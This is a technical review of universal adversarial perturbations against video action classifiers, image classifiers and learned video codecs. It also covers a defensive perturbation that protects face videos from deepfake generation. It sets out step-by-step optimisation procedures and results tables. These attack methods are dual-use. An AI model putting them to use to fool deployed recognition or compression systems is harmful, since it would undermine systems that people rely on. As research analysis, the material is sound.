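The optimisation updates one noise frame at a time. It takes the first photograph, computes both losses for noise frame 1, adjusts that frame and clips it to the budget. It then uses the second photograph to update frame 2, and so on up to frame 32, before returning to frame 1. One pass through 10,000 photographs updates each noise frame about 312 times, each time with a different photograph.

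Kim and colleagues tested the result on three families of video classifier, SlowFast, Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) and NonLocal, each in a 50-layer and a 101-layer version. For comparison, they adapted I2V, an earlier image-to-video attack, to produce one universal perturbation. Like their method, I2V makes perturbed frames differ from the originals, but it doesn't make neighbouring frames differ from each other. In the table, both attacks use the image classifier ResNet-101 as the surrogate and ImageNet photographs as data.

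| Victim model | Kinetics-400: clean accuracy | I2V | BTC-UAP | UCF-101: clean accuracy | I2V | BTC-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-50 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 25.6% | 49.0% |
| SlowFast-101 | 69.8% | 64.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% | 18.5% | 37.0% |
| TPN-50 | 73.9% | 83.9% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 42.6% | 65.4% |
| TPN-101 | 75.0% | 73.6% | 86.2% | 93.6% | 29.2% | 47.7% |
| NonLocal-50 | 69.5% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 86.9% | 25.8% | 49.4% |
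| NonLocal-101 | 69.5% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 88.4% | 41.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | 71.4% | 65.9% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 30.5% | 52.0% |

BTC-UAP beats I2V on all twelve victims, by 13 points on average for Kinetics-400 and 21 for UCF-101. If the 79.3 percent success rate on Kinetics-400 includes videos that the classifiers already got wrong, the perturbation fooled only about 71 percent of the others. Such errors matter less for UCF-101, where the classifiers make few mistakes on clean video and the attack works only about half the time. The attack may work better on Kinetics-400 because its classifiers choose among four times as many labels and are less accurate on clean video, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to change their answer.

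Architecture doesn't predict the outcome well either. The NonLocal-101 classifier is the hardest of the six to fool on Kinetics-400 but the second easiest on UCF-101.

The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of image classifier. On Kinetics-400, the average success rate was 79.3 percent with ResNet-101, 73.4 percent with the older VGG16, and 64.8 percent with the very small SqueezeNet. The advantage over I2V ranged from 21 points with VGG16 to 5 with SqueezeNet.

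In the ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, four noisy copies worked best, as did comparing each noise frame with neighbours up to two frames away. Using four copies and two neighbours was significantly better than using six copies and no neighbours, which takes the same amount of computation, so the temporal loss contributes something that extra computation on single pictures does not. Keeping as few as two of the 32 finished frames and repeating them gave comparable results, which suggests that a simple alternation produces much of the attack's effect.

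This works surprisingly well, given that Xie and colleagues did the opposite and made their noise change smoothly over time. Li and colleagues' single repeated noise image also often worked. Inconsistency between frames clearly helps when the surrogate is an image classifier, but a perturbation can succeed without it.

### No natural images at all

Strictly data-free methods exist for image classifiers, and they replace the photographs with artificial pictures. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports a finding that helps explain why they can work. Its universal perturbation for VGG16 changed the label of 97.4 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs (the fooling rate). The study specified no target label, yet 90.1 percent of all the photographs were classified as "brain coral".

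An earlier explanation was that such a label occupies a huge region of the space of possible images, so moving an image in almost any direction leads there. Zhang and colleagues tested this with random noise. The noise changed the labels of 42.7 percent of the photographs, but only 50 of the 50,000 became "brain coral". They then gave the network the perturbation by itself. The scores it assigned to the labels almost matched its average scores for perturbed photographs. In the deeper layers, the network's response to a perturbed photograph resembled its response to the perturbation alone much more than its response to the original photograph.

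So the noise works by making the network respond to it as if it were an object, not by cancelling what is in the picture. The photograph has little influence on the result. If so, the choice of photographs used to optimise the noise should matter little too. Consistent with this, perturbations computed on photographs from only one of ImageNet's thousand classes worked almost as well as those computed on all of them, although the dominant label depended on the class used.

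Zhang and colleagues optimised the noise without labels by minimising the cosine similarity between the network's output scores for a picture with and without the noise. Running 1,000 iterations takes about a minute on one graphics processor. They could then change the pictures without changing the method. Their synthetic "jigsaw" patterns imitate photographs by having similar neighbouring pixels and both coarse and fine detail. The table shows fooling rates at ε = 10 for noise computed on the attacked network itself.

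| Pictures used to compute the perturbation | VGG16 | VGG19 | GoogleNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photographs | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| 64 photographs | 96.0% | 94.9% | – | – |
| 32 photographs | 93.5% | 93.5% | – | – |
| Jigsaw patterns, varying fineness | 89.5% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| Jigsaw patterns, fixed fineness | 85.6% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 62.9% |
| Plain single-colour pictures | 81.3% | 79.5% | 39.9% | 29.9% |
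| Uniform random noise | 72.3% | 64.4% | 40.3% | 47.2% |

Using 32 photographs instead of the full training set lowers the fooling rate by 4 points or less on the two VGG networks, provided the attacker varies the photographs by cropping, rotating and flipping them. Using only artificial pictures lowers it more, though the drop varies widely by network, with 3 points lost on GoogleNet and 25 on ResNet-152. The fooling rate also depends on how closely the artificial pictures imitate real ones. Random noise is a poor substitute, presumably because networks rarely process anything like it in normal use.

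A perturbation that works on the network used to compute it may fail on other networks. The jigsaw perturbation computed on VGG16 fooled the closely related VGG19 on 76.8 percent of photographs but ResNet-152 on only 38.4 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack without a surrogate. They added a plain checkerboard pattern, with no optimisation, to each photograph, and average accuracy across eight image classifiers fell to 25.3 percent. With random noise instead, accuracy was 67.3 percent. The limit in this test was a tenth of the colour range (about 25 on the 0–255 scale), two and a half times the usual limit. As with random procedural noise on video, a regular structure was far more harmful than unstructured noise.

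Lee and colleagues obtain better artificial pictures from an unlikely source, the perturbation itself. Partway through the optimisation, they amplified the noise so that it was visible and ran it through a classifier. The whole picture came out as "safe" (the kind for valuables), but cropped parts came out as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Different regions of the noise therefore contain features of different objects, which is what random noise and jigsaw patterns lack. The method uses these regions as its training pictures:

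1. Add random noise to the current perturbation.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size.
3. Rotate each region slightly, rescale it, or cut it into four blocks and shuffle them.
4. Add the perturbation to each region and run the result through the surrogate.
5. Adjust the perturbation to make the activations in the surrogate's convolutional layers as large as possible, giving more weight to regions that the perturbation has so far affected little.

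The last step relies on an older idea that a network whose layers are all strongly overactive can no longer pick out the features of a photograph. Without the regions, the third step is useless or harmful. Transforming plain random noise lowered the fooling rate because noise contains no objects to rotate or rescale.

At ε = 10, the method fooled the five networks Lee and colleagues used to compute it on an average of 90.0 percent of photographs, compared with 84.1 percent for jigsaw patterns. Most of the gain comes from ResNet-152, where the method's rate was 85.7 percent and the jigsaw patterns' was 65.4 percent. On GoogleNet, the method did worse than jigsaw patterns, at 81.4 percent compared with 87.6 percent.

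More surprisingly, the data-free perturbations of Lee and colleagues worked better on unseen networks than those of SGA-UAP, a leading method that uses ImageNet photographs. They averaged 70.4 percent on these networks, compared with 63.9 percent for SGA-UAP. On the network used to compute the noise, SGA-UAP was better, at 95.9 percent on average. The data-free method's advantage on unseen networks may not come from avoiding photographs, because it also rotates, rescales and shuffles its pictures, which is a standard way to improve transfer. A fair comparison would add the same transformations to SGA-UAP.

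"Data-free" here also means only that the perturbation's values don't come from natural images. The procedure as a whole still benefits from such images. The surrogate and all the victims were trained on ImageNet, so the surrogate's weights contain a great deal of information about the photographs in the test. Lee and colleagues chose several settings by trying them on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs. Their algorithm also stops when regular checks of the fooling rate no longer show an improvement, and those checks require some pictures.

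The method works poorly on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. A perturbation computed on one such network, DeiT3, fooled that network on only 9.5 percent of photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because they designed their objective for convolutional layers.

None of these four papers presents an optimised, strictly data-free perturbation for video. Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested theirs only on still images. The nearest result for video is the procedural noise with random parameters, which requires neither footage nor a surrogate and succeeded 40 to 53 percent of the time. An optimised version looks easy to test, because Kim and colleagues' two losses can be computed on any picture, so an attacker could use jigsaw patterns instead of photographs.

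### What each reduction in data costs

Comparisons within a single study show more reliably how much giving up data lowers the success rate, because different papers also use different victims and budgets. The first row below covers both kinds of procedural noise and all three datasets. The jigsaw row gives the average for the four networks in the table above and AlexNet, an older network.

| What the attacker gives up | Setting | Success before | Success after |
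|---|---|---|---|
| Videos from the victim's dataset, for videos from another | C3D as surrogate and victim, ε = 8 | 86–96% | 80–93% |
| Video frames, for photographs | Image surrogate, six Kinetics-400 classifiers, ε = 16 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| Video frames, for photographs | Image surrogate, six UCF-101 classifiers, ε = 16 | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| Photographs, for jigsaw patterns | Five image classifiers, full access, ε = 10 | 94.2% | 84.1% |
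| Videos, surrogate and optimisation together | Procedural noise on video, ε = 8 | 80–93% | 40–53% |

In a test on UCF-101, Kim and colleagues got marginally better results with ImageNet photographs than with video frames from the victim's own dataset. This is less surprising given that their method uses only one frame from each video, so the video frames contained no real motion either.

Giving up natural images is the first step that causes a substantial loss, 10 points on average and far more on ResNet-152. That figure comes from still images and may differ for video. The last row shows a much larger loss of 35 to 43 points, but it removes the surrogate and the optimisation along with the data, so it does not show how much of that loss a data-free method with a surrogate could recover.

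The table omits one step, replacing a video surrogate with an image classifier. On UCF-101, U3D fooled I3D more than 80 percent of the time at ε = 8, while BTC-UAP averaged only 52 percent with twice the budget, ε = 16. Doubling the budget raised the average fooling rate of one of Lee and colleagues' image perturbations from 50 to 87 percent. The image surrogate may not explain BTC-UAP's lower rate, however, because BTC-UAP was tested on different and mostly newer classifiers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which used the same victims for both kinds of surrogate, perturbations computed on image classifiers usually fooled unseen video models more often than those computed on other video models.

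## How does a short perturbation cover a video of any length from any starting frame?

An attacker can cover a video of any length by looping a perturbation of 16 or 32 frames. The attacker cannot see where the model cuts the video into clips, so the first frame of the perturbation may be added to, for example, the seventh frame of a clip.

### Repetition and temporal shift

When a perturbation of N frames repeats, frame t of the video receives noise frame

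((t − 1) mod N) + 1,

where "mod N" is the remainder after division by N. With N = 4, a ten-frame video receives noise frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2.

A temporal shift of s frames means starting at noise frame s + 1 and returning to frame 1 after the last frame. A 4-frame perturbation shifted by 3 runs in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. A model that reads four frames at a time receives the noise frames in this order if its clip begins at frame 4, 8 or 12 of the video.

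Because the noise loops, an attacker with N noise frames has to prepare for only N possible orders, however long the video is. With 16 frames, all but one of the 16 orders include the last frame followed by the first, so frame 16 followed by frame 1 has to be as effective as frame 7 followed by frame 8.

If the loop is as long as the classifier's clip, every clip contains each noise frame exactly once. With a longer loop, a clip contains only part of the noise, so each clip-length part has to fool the classifier by itself.

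### The boundary effect

Li, Neupane and colleagues call the damage from misalignment the boundary effect in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), the final version of the C3D study. Correctly guessing when the first clip began would not prevent this effect, because many systems use overlapping clips. If a 16-frame window moves forward 8 frames at a time, every second clip begins with noise frame 9.

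To test how much a frame's position in a clip affects its perturbation, Li and colleagues computed single-video perturbations for C3D on the UCF-101 test videos. They cut each video at different starting points, so that the same frame appeared at different positions, and compared the noise it received at each one. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means unrelated patterns. Moving a frame by one position changed most of its noise, as the correlation between adjacent positions was only 0.32 to 0.47. Between positions 5 and 9, it was 0.39.

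Universal noise can also fail when it is misaligned with the video. In one clip of a person applying lipstick, a universal perturbation optimised for perfect alignment fooled C3D at only four of the 16 shifts (0, 1, 2 and 15). A shift of 15 still works because the loop is then only one frame out of place.

To solve this, the noise has to shift relative to the clip during training, as in the unsynchronised flicker of Pony and colleagues. Varying the footage alone is not enough. Li and colleagues trained on clips taken at all possible strides, where a stride is the distance from the start of one clip to the start of the next. This changes the footage under the noise, but noise frame 1 still always falls on the first frame of the clip.

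### Training on every shift

The generator takes 100 random numbers as input, rather than a video, and produces 16 frames of noise. Li and colleagues trained it to make C3D mislabel one chosen action but still label all other actions correctly.

Let q be the probability that C3D assigns to the correct label after the noise is added to the clip. The loss is −log(1 − q) for clips of the chosen action and −log q for all other clips. If q is 0.9, the loss is about 2.3 for a clip of the chosen action and 0.1 for any other clip. If q is 0.1, the two values swap. The generator minimises the sum over all clips, with a weight λ on the chosen action. A smaller λ puts more emphasis on keeping the other clips correctly classified.

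The training of the circular version works as follows:

1. The generator produces 16 noise frames, with every value between −10 and +10.
2. A separate unit shifts the noise by between 0 and 15 frames, wrapping round at the end.
3. The shifted noise goes onto a batch of training clips. Half show the chosen action, since otherwise the other 100 actions in UCF-101 would swamp it.
4. C3D scores the clips, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's weights to lower the loss. C3D itself stays fixed.

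The objective adds up the loss over all 16 shifts, so noise that works only in its original order scores badly. Li and colleagues compared the result with a fixed-start version, which omits step 2, and with a version whose generator produces one noise image and uses it on every frame. Misalignment can't affect the one-image version, because shifting identical frames changes nothing.

When the noise and the clip were aligned, the attack could spare other actions with almost no loss of success on the chosen one. With "apply lipstick" as the chosen action, universal noise designed without regard to other actions fooled C3D on 84.0 percent of lipstick clips, but C3D correctly labelled only 45.2 percent of other clips. It labelled archery as "swing", for example, and biking as "golf swing". When the noise was also designed to spare other actions, it fooled C3D on 84.5 percent of lipstick clips,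 and C3D correctly labelled 88.0 percent of other clips.

Li and colleagues also tested two gestures from Jester, a dataset of short clips showing 27 hand gestures. The figures for noise longer than one frame are averages over all shifts, except in the rows marked "none" and "aligned".

| Chosen action | Noise | Chosen action mislabelled | Other actions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick (UCF-101) | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
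| | Fixed start, aligned | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| | Fixed start | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| | Circular | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| | One repeated image | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Slide hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | Fixed start | 52.4% | 82.4% |
| | Circular | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| | One repeated image | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Shake hand (Jester) | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | Fixed start | 57.8% | – |
| | Circular | 79.0% | 57.8% |
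| | One repeated image | 70.9% | 54.8% |

Training on every shift raised the average success rate by 16 to 33 percentage points. With perfect alignment, the fixed-start version was only slightly better than the circular one. In one passage, the paper swaps the circular version's two UCF-101 figures (84.0 and 87.5). It also uses 57.8 in two different roles for "shake hand", which may be a copying error. Neither problem would change the ranking of the two versions.

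The attack did not spare the other gestures when it targeted "shake hand". Accuracy on them fell from 89.9 percent to less than 60 percent, which Li and colleagues still consider reasonable. That seems generous, since a system that mislabels two in five ordinary gestures would attract the attention the attack is meant to avoid. They suggest "shake hand" is hard to disguise because no other gesture in the dataset has a similar motion, whereas "slide hand right" closely resembles "slide two fingers right".

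On UCF-101, the frames of the circular perturbation looked much alike, which helps explain why one repeated image can be enough. On Jester, they changed more over time. Li and colleagues conjecture that C3D recognises UCF-101 actions mostly from their appearance but needs motion to tell gestures apart. This fits the results for "shake hand", where the repeated image's success rate was 8 points lower than that of noise that changed. Training on shifts probably also makes the frames more alike, because each one has to work at every position in the clip.

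A perturbation can tolerate shifts without this kind of training. Kim and colleagues shifted their finished 32-frame perturbation by one to eight frames on UCF-101 videos, and its success rate stayed about the same. Their surrogate is an image classifier, so the optimisation does not depend on clip boundaries.

### How long should the loop be?

The obvious choice for the perturbation's length is the classifier's clip length. Li and colleagues used 16 noise frames for a network that reads 16 frames. An attacker who has never seen the victim model may not know its clip length, but the two lengths do not have to match, since Kim and colleagues' 32-frame perturbation also worked on 64-frame clips. Another option is the length of the codec's group of pictures, which matters if the noisy video is compressed before it reaches the model.

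In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues choose the length of their training clips based on the span of frames that a video encoder mixes together. The clips need not be the same length as the noise loop. Their perturbation is defensive. A person adds it to videos before posting them to stop others from generating convincing fakes.

The two main ways to make such fakes are to fine-tune a video generator on a collection of the person's clips and to give an image-to-video generator a single frame as a reference. In both cases, an encoder first compresses the material into a smaller block of numbers called a latent, which a decoder can turn back into video. Noise that corrupts the latent should therefore interfere with both methods.

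The encoder compresses time as well as space, so each position in the latent combines information from several frames. Huang and colleagues measured how far this mixing reaches in the encoders of two open generators, LTX-2.3 and Wan2.2. They encoded an all-black video and a copy with one white frame, then compared the two latents at the middle position. They repeated this with the white frame in every possible place to measure how strongly each frame affects that position. Both encoders are causal, meaning they use only the current and earlier frames, and earlier frames had less influence the further back they were. The range of frames with any influence is called the temporal receptive field.

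### Why simpler noise fails against a video encoder

Mixing frames can undo noise that works on still images. Huang and colleagues optimised noise separately for each frame, and a single protected frame came out of the decoder almost black. When they encoded the frames together as a video, the first frames were damaged but the picture gradually recovered. A video made by repeating one protected frame stayed almost black. The recovery therefore seems to depend on differences between frames, which let the encoder get usable information about the scene from earlier frames and their different noise.

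Noise optimised for a whole 25-frame video solved this problem and protected every frame. But it lost most of its effect when the video was cut to its last nine frames, and it did not protect a different 25-frame video at all. Cutting the video changes both its starting frame and how much history the encoder has, so the loss of protection after cutting is close to the boundary effect in C3D.

One noise image repeated on every frame also failed, although it worked in Li and colleagues' tests. It mainly damaged the early frames. Giving more weight to the later positions during the optimisation spread the damage, but the content remained recognisable. The two results are compatible because fooling C3D requires only that another label score higher, while the protective noise has to ruin the picture throughout the video.

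### Training on sliding windows

Huang and colleagues' method, TC-UAP (for "temporally consistent universal adversarial perturbation"), uses N = 9 noise frames for each person. The training goes like this:

1. Take one of the person's training videos and repeat the nine noise frames over its full length.
2. Choose a random starting frame and cut out a window of L frames, with and without the noise.
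3. Encode both windows and measure the distance between their latents.
4. Adjust the noise to increase that distance, and clip it to the budget.

The window starts at a random point, so it can begin with any of the nine noise frames, and the training covers shifts much as Li and colleagues' did. The window also limits memory use because the encoder never processes a full video.

L has to cover most of the receptive field. Early positions in a window have little history and later ones have nearly as much as they would in a long video, so training prepares the noise for both. The study doesn't give a value for L or a reason for choosing nine noise frames. It shows that a loop of nine works, but not that nine is better than, say, five or 16.

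Two further parts of the method make neighbouring noise frames similar. The first is a rule for building them. Each frame equals the average of all earlier noise frames plus an adjustment that the optimisation learns:

δₙ = (δ₁ + … + δₙ₋₁) / (n − 1) + θₙ, with δ₁ = θ₁.

If the learned values θ at one pixel are 4, 1 and −2, the noise there is 4 in the first frame, 4 + 1 = 5 in the second, and 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 in the third, where 4.5 is the average of 4 and 5. If every value after the first were zero, the noise would be the same in every frame. The second part is an extra loss that rewards noise that still changes the latent after each pair of adjacent frames is averaged.

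### How well it protects

The main experiments used three collections of face videos, with 20 people from each. For each person, Huang and colleagues optimised the noise on 15 clips and tested it on another 15. Each clip had 121 frames, so the nine-frame loop repeated more than 13 times.

Protection was measured by the cosine similarity between face-recognition features of the generated faces and the real person's face. On LTX-2.3, similarity was 0.60 to 0.63 without protection. TC-UAP reduced it to between 0.08 and 0.16 when the generator had been fine-tuned on the clips, and to between 0.13 and 0.28 when it used one reference frame. The best of three rival methods reached 0.43 to 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.18 to 0.31 with one reference frame. All three were made for still images, so they were fairly easy to beat on fine-tuning, where the encoder processes whole videos.

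The noise is probably visible. It can change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which is about 25 on the 0–255 scale if the software represents pixel values from 0 to 1, or 13 if it uses −1 to 1. The study does not specify which range it uses. On VMAF, an automatic estimate of how good a video looks to people, the protected clips scored 83 to 85. The originals scored about 100, clips with random noise of the same maximum size scored 93 to 94, and the rival methods scored 53 to 83.

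These tests show that one perturbation works on new clips of the same person, but not that it transfers to an unseen encoder, because the method assumes full access to the encoder under attack. TC-UAP also gave the lowest face similarity overall on Wan2.2, but Huang and colleagues do not report testing noise computed on one of the two encoders on the other. They also do not test one person's noise on another person's videos.

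### Should neighbouring noise frames be alike?

Huang and colleagues made neighbouring frames of the perturbation similar so that averaging would not remove it. Anyone who downloads a protected video can average each frame with its neighbours before using it, which also averages the noise. If the noise at a pixel alternates between +10 and −10, the average of two adjacent frames is 0 and the average of five is +2 or −2. If the noise is +10 in every frame, it stays at +10.

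They measured what survives by comparing the effect on the latent before and after such a filter T:

ρ = ‖E(T(V + δ)) − E(T(V))‖² / ‖E(V + δ) − E(V)‖²,

where E is the encoder. A value of 1 means that the noise has kept its full effect and 0 that it has lost all of it. For noise optimised independently on each frame, ρ fell almost to zero under all seven filters they tried, which included averaging two or five frames and dropping 30 percent of frames. The more similar the neighbouring noise frames, the more of the effect survived. *UVCG* (2024), which presents another way to protect videos from generative editing, describes a related obstacle: consistency between frames can help restore content whose frames carry separate perturbations.

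This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose method, BTC-UAP, gets its strength from making neighbouring frames dissimilar. But the two groups tested different conditions. Kim and colleagues fed the perturbed video directly to action classifiers, and their main experiments include no frame averaging. Huang and colleagues had full access to the encoders they tested and looked specifically at what happens after filtering.

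Their ablation suggests how the two findings can both be true. The table gives face similarity on TalkVid, one of the three collections, after fine-tuning LTX-2.3 on the clips. Lower values mean better protection, and the value is 0.623 without any noise or filter.

| Noise | No filter | Five-frame average | Gaussian filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to each clip | 0.001 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.503 |
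| TC-UAP without the rule for building frames | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| TC-UAP without the averaging loss | 0.061 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Full TC-UAP | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.097 |

The full method is the weakest of the four without a filter but the strongest after any of the three filters. Noise that can vary from frame to frame is more powerful on an unfiltered video, but filtering weakens it more. The second row is the best guide to how a universal perturbation with dissimilar frames would perform, and there the filters weaken the protection without removing it. Even the tailored noise may not be "fully erased", as Huang and colleagues put it, since similarity stays below 0.623. Some of that remaining difference could come from the filters themselves, which blur moving faces.

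The trade-off does not apply to copying from a single reference frame. In that case, removing the rule for building frames weakened the protection even without a filter and raised the similarity from 0.275 to 0.415. Huang and colleagues explain that the noise then concentrates on a few frames, which may not include the one the copier picks.

The two methods also define similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compare the features an image classifier computes from images with the noise added, whereas Huang and colleagues compare the noise frames directly. Two noise frames can share much of their pixel pattern and still produce different features, so averaging might weaken BTC-UAP less than its name suggests. If BTC-UAP repeats only two noise frames, as in one of Kim and colleagues' tests, averaging adjacent frames would leave the same mean noise on every frame. The attack would then work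 only if that mean noise could fool the classifier by itself, as Li and colleagues' single repeated image often did.

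## Why match the perturbation's length to the codec's group of pictures?

RoVISQ, Chang and colleagues' attack on the codec, adds faint noise to a video before compression to worsen the decoded picture, enlarge the compressed video, or both. Chang and colleagues made the noise as long as one group of pictures (GOP) because the frames in a GOP depend on one another. Kim and colleagues, who attacked classifiers directly, required only that the noise be no longer than the video.

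There is a good reason to consider a whole GOP when optimising the noise, but it is much less clear that the noise itself has to be the same length.

### How an error spreads

A codec predicts each frame from frames it has already decoded, because the viewer's decoder never has the originals. The encoder decodes its own output as it goes so that it can predict from the same imperfect copies. For a P frame, it adds the rounded residual to the prediction and predicts the next frame from the result.

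Suppose a pixel in a motionless scene has a true value of 100 in every frame, and an attacker adds 10 to it in frame 1 only. If the codec decodes frame 1 accurately, the stored value is 110, so the residual in frame 2 is −10. A codec that rounds residuals to the nearest multiple of 24 stores 0, and the pixel stays at 110. The same happens in every later frame until the next I frame. A codec that rounds to multiples of 5 stores −10 and corrects the error in frame 2, but it uses bits that the clean video would not have needed.

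If the attacker adds +10 to every frame, the prediction already contains the noise and the residual is zero. If the noise instead alternates between +10 and −10, every prediction is wrong by 20. Noise that changes over time therefore gives the codec more to encode. Real codecs round groups of values or network features instead of single pixels, but they also have to either use more bits or leave errors in place.

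Chang and colleagues saw the most damage to the attacked videos in frames with fast motion or sudden scene changes. Prediction works badly on these frames even without an attack, so the residual is large and rounding removes more of it.

### Three coding orders

How far an error spreads depends on which frames the codec uses as references. Chang and colleagues tested three arrangements of reference frames, each in a different learned codec: DVC (2019), HLVC (2020) and FVC (2021).

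In non-hierarchical coding, the codec predicts each frame from the one before it. Hierarchical-P coding also predicts only from earlier frames, but it arranges frames in levels, so a frame can refer to an important frame several places back. Hierarchical-B coding predicts from both earlier and later frames. In a simple version, the codec first processes frames 1 and 11, then predicts frame 6 from both, and then predicts the remaining frames between them.

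The table shows what happens to an error in frame 6. The two hierarchical rows are simple examples, and codecs can arrange the levels in other ways.

| Coding order | Codec in the tests | Reference for frame 6 | Other frames that an error in frame 6 can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hierarchical | DVC | Frame 5 | 7 to 10 |
| Hierarchical-P | FVC | Frame 5 | None, if later frames refer to frames 5, 7 and 9 instead |
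| Hierarchical-B | HLVC | Frames 1 and 11 | 2 to 5 and 7 to 10 |

A hierarchy reduces the number of predictions between an I frame and the other frames. Frame 10 is nine predictions away from the I frame without a hierarchy, whereas no frame has to be more than about four away with hierarchical-B coding. But a hierarchy also makes some frames much more important than others.

Chang and colleagues argue that hierarchical codecs are more vulnerable because they combine information from several perturbed frames. Their universal noise, when designed to raise bit rate, increased the bits used by an average of 33 percent for DVC, 40 percent for FVC and 50 percent for HLVC. This ranking fits their argument, but FVC and HLVC also clean up decoded frames with an extra network, which Chang and colleagues give as another possible cause. No test changes the coding order within one codec.

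Using both earlier and later frames can also weaken noise that the attacker has not optimised jointly across them. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* reports that, with noise optimised separately for each frame, the early part of the video stayed damaged when the encoders could use only earlier frames, but it too recovered once they could also use later ones. An attacker therefore has good reason to optimise over all the frames that a codec combines.

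### One loss for a whole GOP

RoVISQ does this by averaging its loss over a GOP. Let G be the number of frames in the GOP. For frame t, let xₜ be the clean original, bₜ the compressed data after the attacker has added noise, and yₜ the decoded frame. The average number of bits and the average distortion are

Q₀ = (1/G) · [ R(b₁) + … + R(b_G) ],

Q₁ = (1/G) · [ D(x₁, y₁) + … + D(x_G, y_G) ],

where R counts bits and D is usually the mean squared error. Each yₜ comes from the codec's real sequence of predictions, so the gradient for one noise frame includes its effect on every frame that depends on it.

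The attack has three versions:

- The video quality attack raises Q₁ while keeping Q₀ close to its value for the clean video.
- The bandwidth attack raises Q₀ while keeping Q₁ close to its clean value.
- The RD attack (for "rate–distortion") raises Q₀ + λQ₁. This is the quantity that the codec's designers trained it to minimise.

The paper's combined formula appears to contain a misprint, because it adds the change in bit rate to the quantity that the quality attack maximises, which would reward the attack for changing the bit rate. The bandwidth formula has the same problem with distortion. The noise that Chang and colleagues tailored to single videos kept the bit rate almost fixed in quality attacks and the distortion almost fixed in bandwidth attacks, so their code presumably subtracts these terms.

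For the universal version, Chang and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows the victim's coding order or quality setting, or where each GOP begins. Training therefore covers all of them:

1. Take a training video and one of the three coding orders.
2. Take one of four values of λ: 256, 512, 1024 or 2048. A higher value gives a better picture and uses more bits.
3. For each GOP in the video, shift the noise by a random number of frames.
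4. Add the noise, run the frames through the codec in its own coding order, and compute the loss.
5. Average the loss over all videos, coding orders and values of λ.
6. Change the noise by a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip it to ε = 10/255.

Steps 4 to 6 are the usual optimisation for a universal perturbation, with a codec in place of the classifier. There are 50 iterations, so each iteration changes a noise value by at most 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. In the tests, each coding order belongs to a different codec, so the procedure seems to train one perturbation on all three codecs at once, at four quality settings each.

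### Ten frames or eleven?

G is 10 for the non-hierarchical and hierarchical-P codecs but 11 for the hierarchical-B codec. Chang and colleagues do not explain how one perturbation fits both lengths.

A 10-frame loop would be enough to stay aligned with all three codecs. In the hierarchical-B codec, each GOP contains eleven frames, but its last frame is also the first frame of the next GOP, so a new GOP begins every ten frames. Noise frame 1 therefore falls on the first frame of every GOP (video frames 1, 11, 21 and so on).

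An 11-frame loop would not fit because adjacent GOPs share a frame. That frame would need noise frame 11 as the end of the first GOP and noise frame 1 as the start of the second, but it can carry only one. If the loop continued without restarting, it would shift by one frame relative to each new GOP. The 10-frame reading is therefore more natural, although the paper does not confirm it.

A bigger problem is that Chang and colleagues trained the universal noise on Vimeo-90K, whose clips they describe as having seven frames each. A ten-frame GOP does not fit in one of these clips. They may have joined clips, repeated frames, or used a shorter GOP in training, but they do not mention doing any of these. If they trained on seven-frame chains and tested on ten-frame GOPs, their results would show that the attack does not need an exact match.

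They also do not explain how they fitted the noise to larger pictures. The Vimeo-90K clips measure 448 by 256 pixels, and some of the test videos measure 1920 by 1080.

### How much damage it does to learned codecs

The tests used three sets of standard videos from the development of H.265, called classes B, C and D. The noise came from Vimeo-90K, so this is a fair test on unseen videos from another source.

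Noise tailored to each video was much stronger than universal noise. The table averages the results over the three codecs, three sets of videos and four quality settings.

| Attack | Tailored: PSNR | Tailored: bits | Universal: PSNR | Universal: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | −4.0 dB | +1% | −2.8 dB | +18% |
| Bandwidth | −0.01 dB | +100% | −0.5 dB | +41% |
| RD | −4.2 dB | +91% | −3.1 dB | +36% |

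The paper calls the universal attacks "slightly less powerful", which understates the difference for bit rate. Tailored noise doubled the number of bits without visibly changing the decoded picture, while universal noise caused less than half that increase. Universal noise was also worse at changing one quantity without affecting the other. The quality attack is meant to leave the bit rate unchanged so that nobody monitoring it notices, but the universal version raised it by 14 to 22 percent, depending on the codec and the videos.

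For comparison, Chang and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0–255 scale, so its average power was at least as high as that of any perturbation limited to ±10. The noise lowered PSNR by 1.5 dB and added 16 percent to the bits on average. The universal RD attack had roughly twice the effect on both measures, so the pattern of the noise matters.

However, the drop in PSNR does not show that errors built up from frame to frame. The attack's loss compares decoded frames with the clean originals, and the reported PSNR values probably do too. On class C, DVC's PSNR without an attack was 31.2 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 49. If noise of ±10 at every pixel survived compression intact and was unrelated to the codec's own errors, it would add 100 to that figure and lower PSNR to 26.4 dB, a drop of 4.8 dB without any accumulation.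 The universal quality attack caused a drop of 3.1 dB in this test. It may do more damage than random noise mostly because compression removes less of it.

The attack did more harm at high quality settings. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the higher bit rate, which makes the codec less likely to discard the noise.
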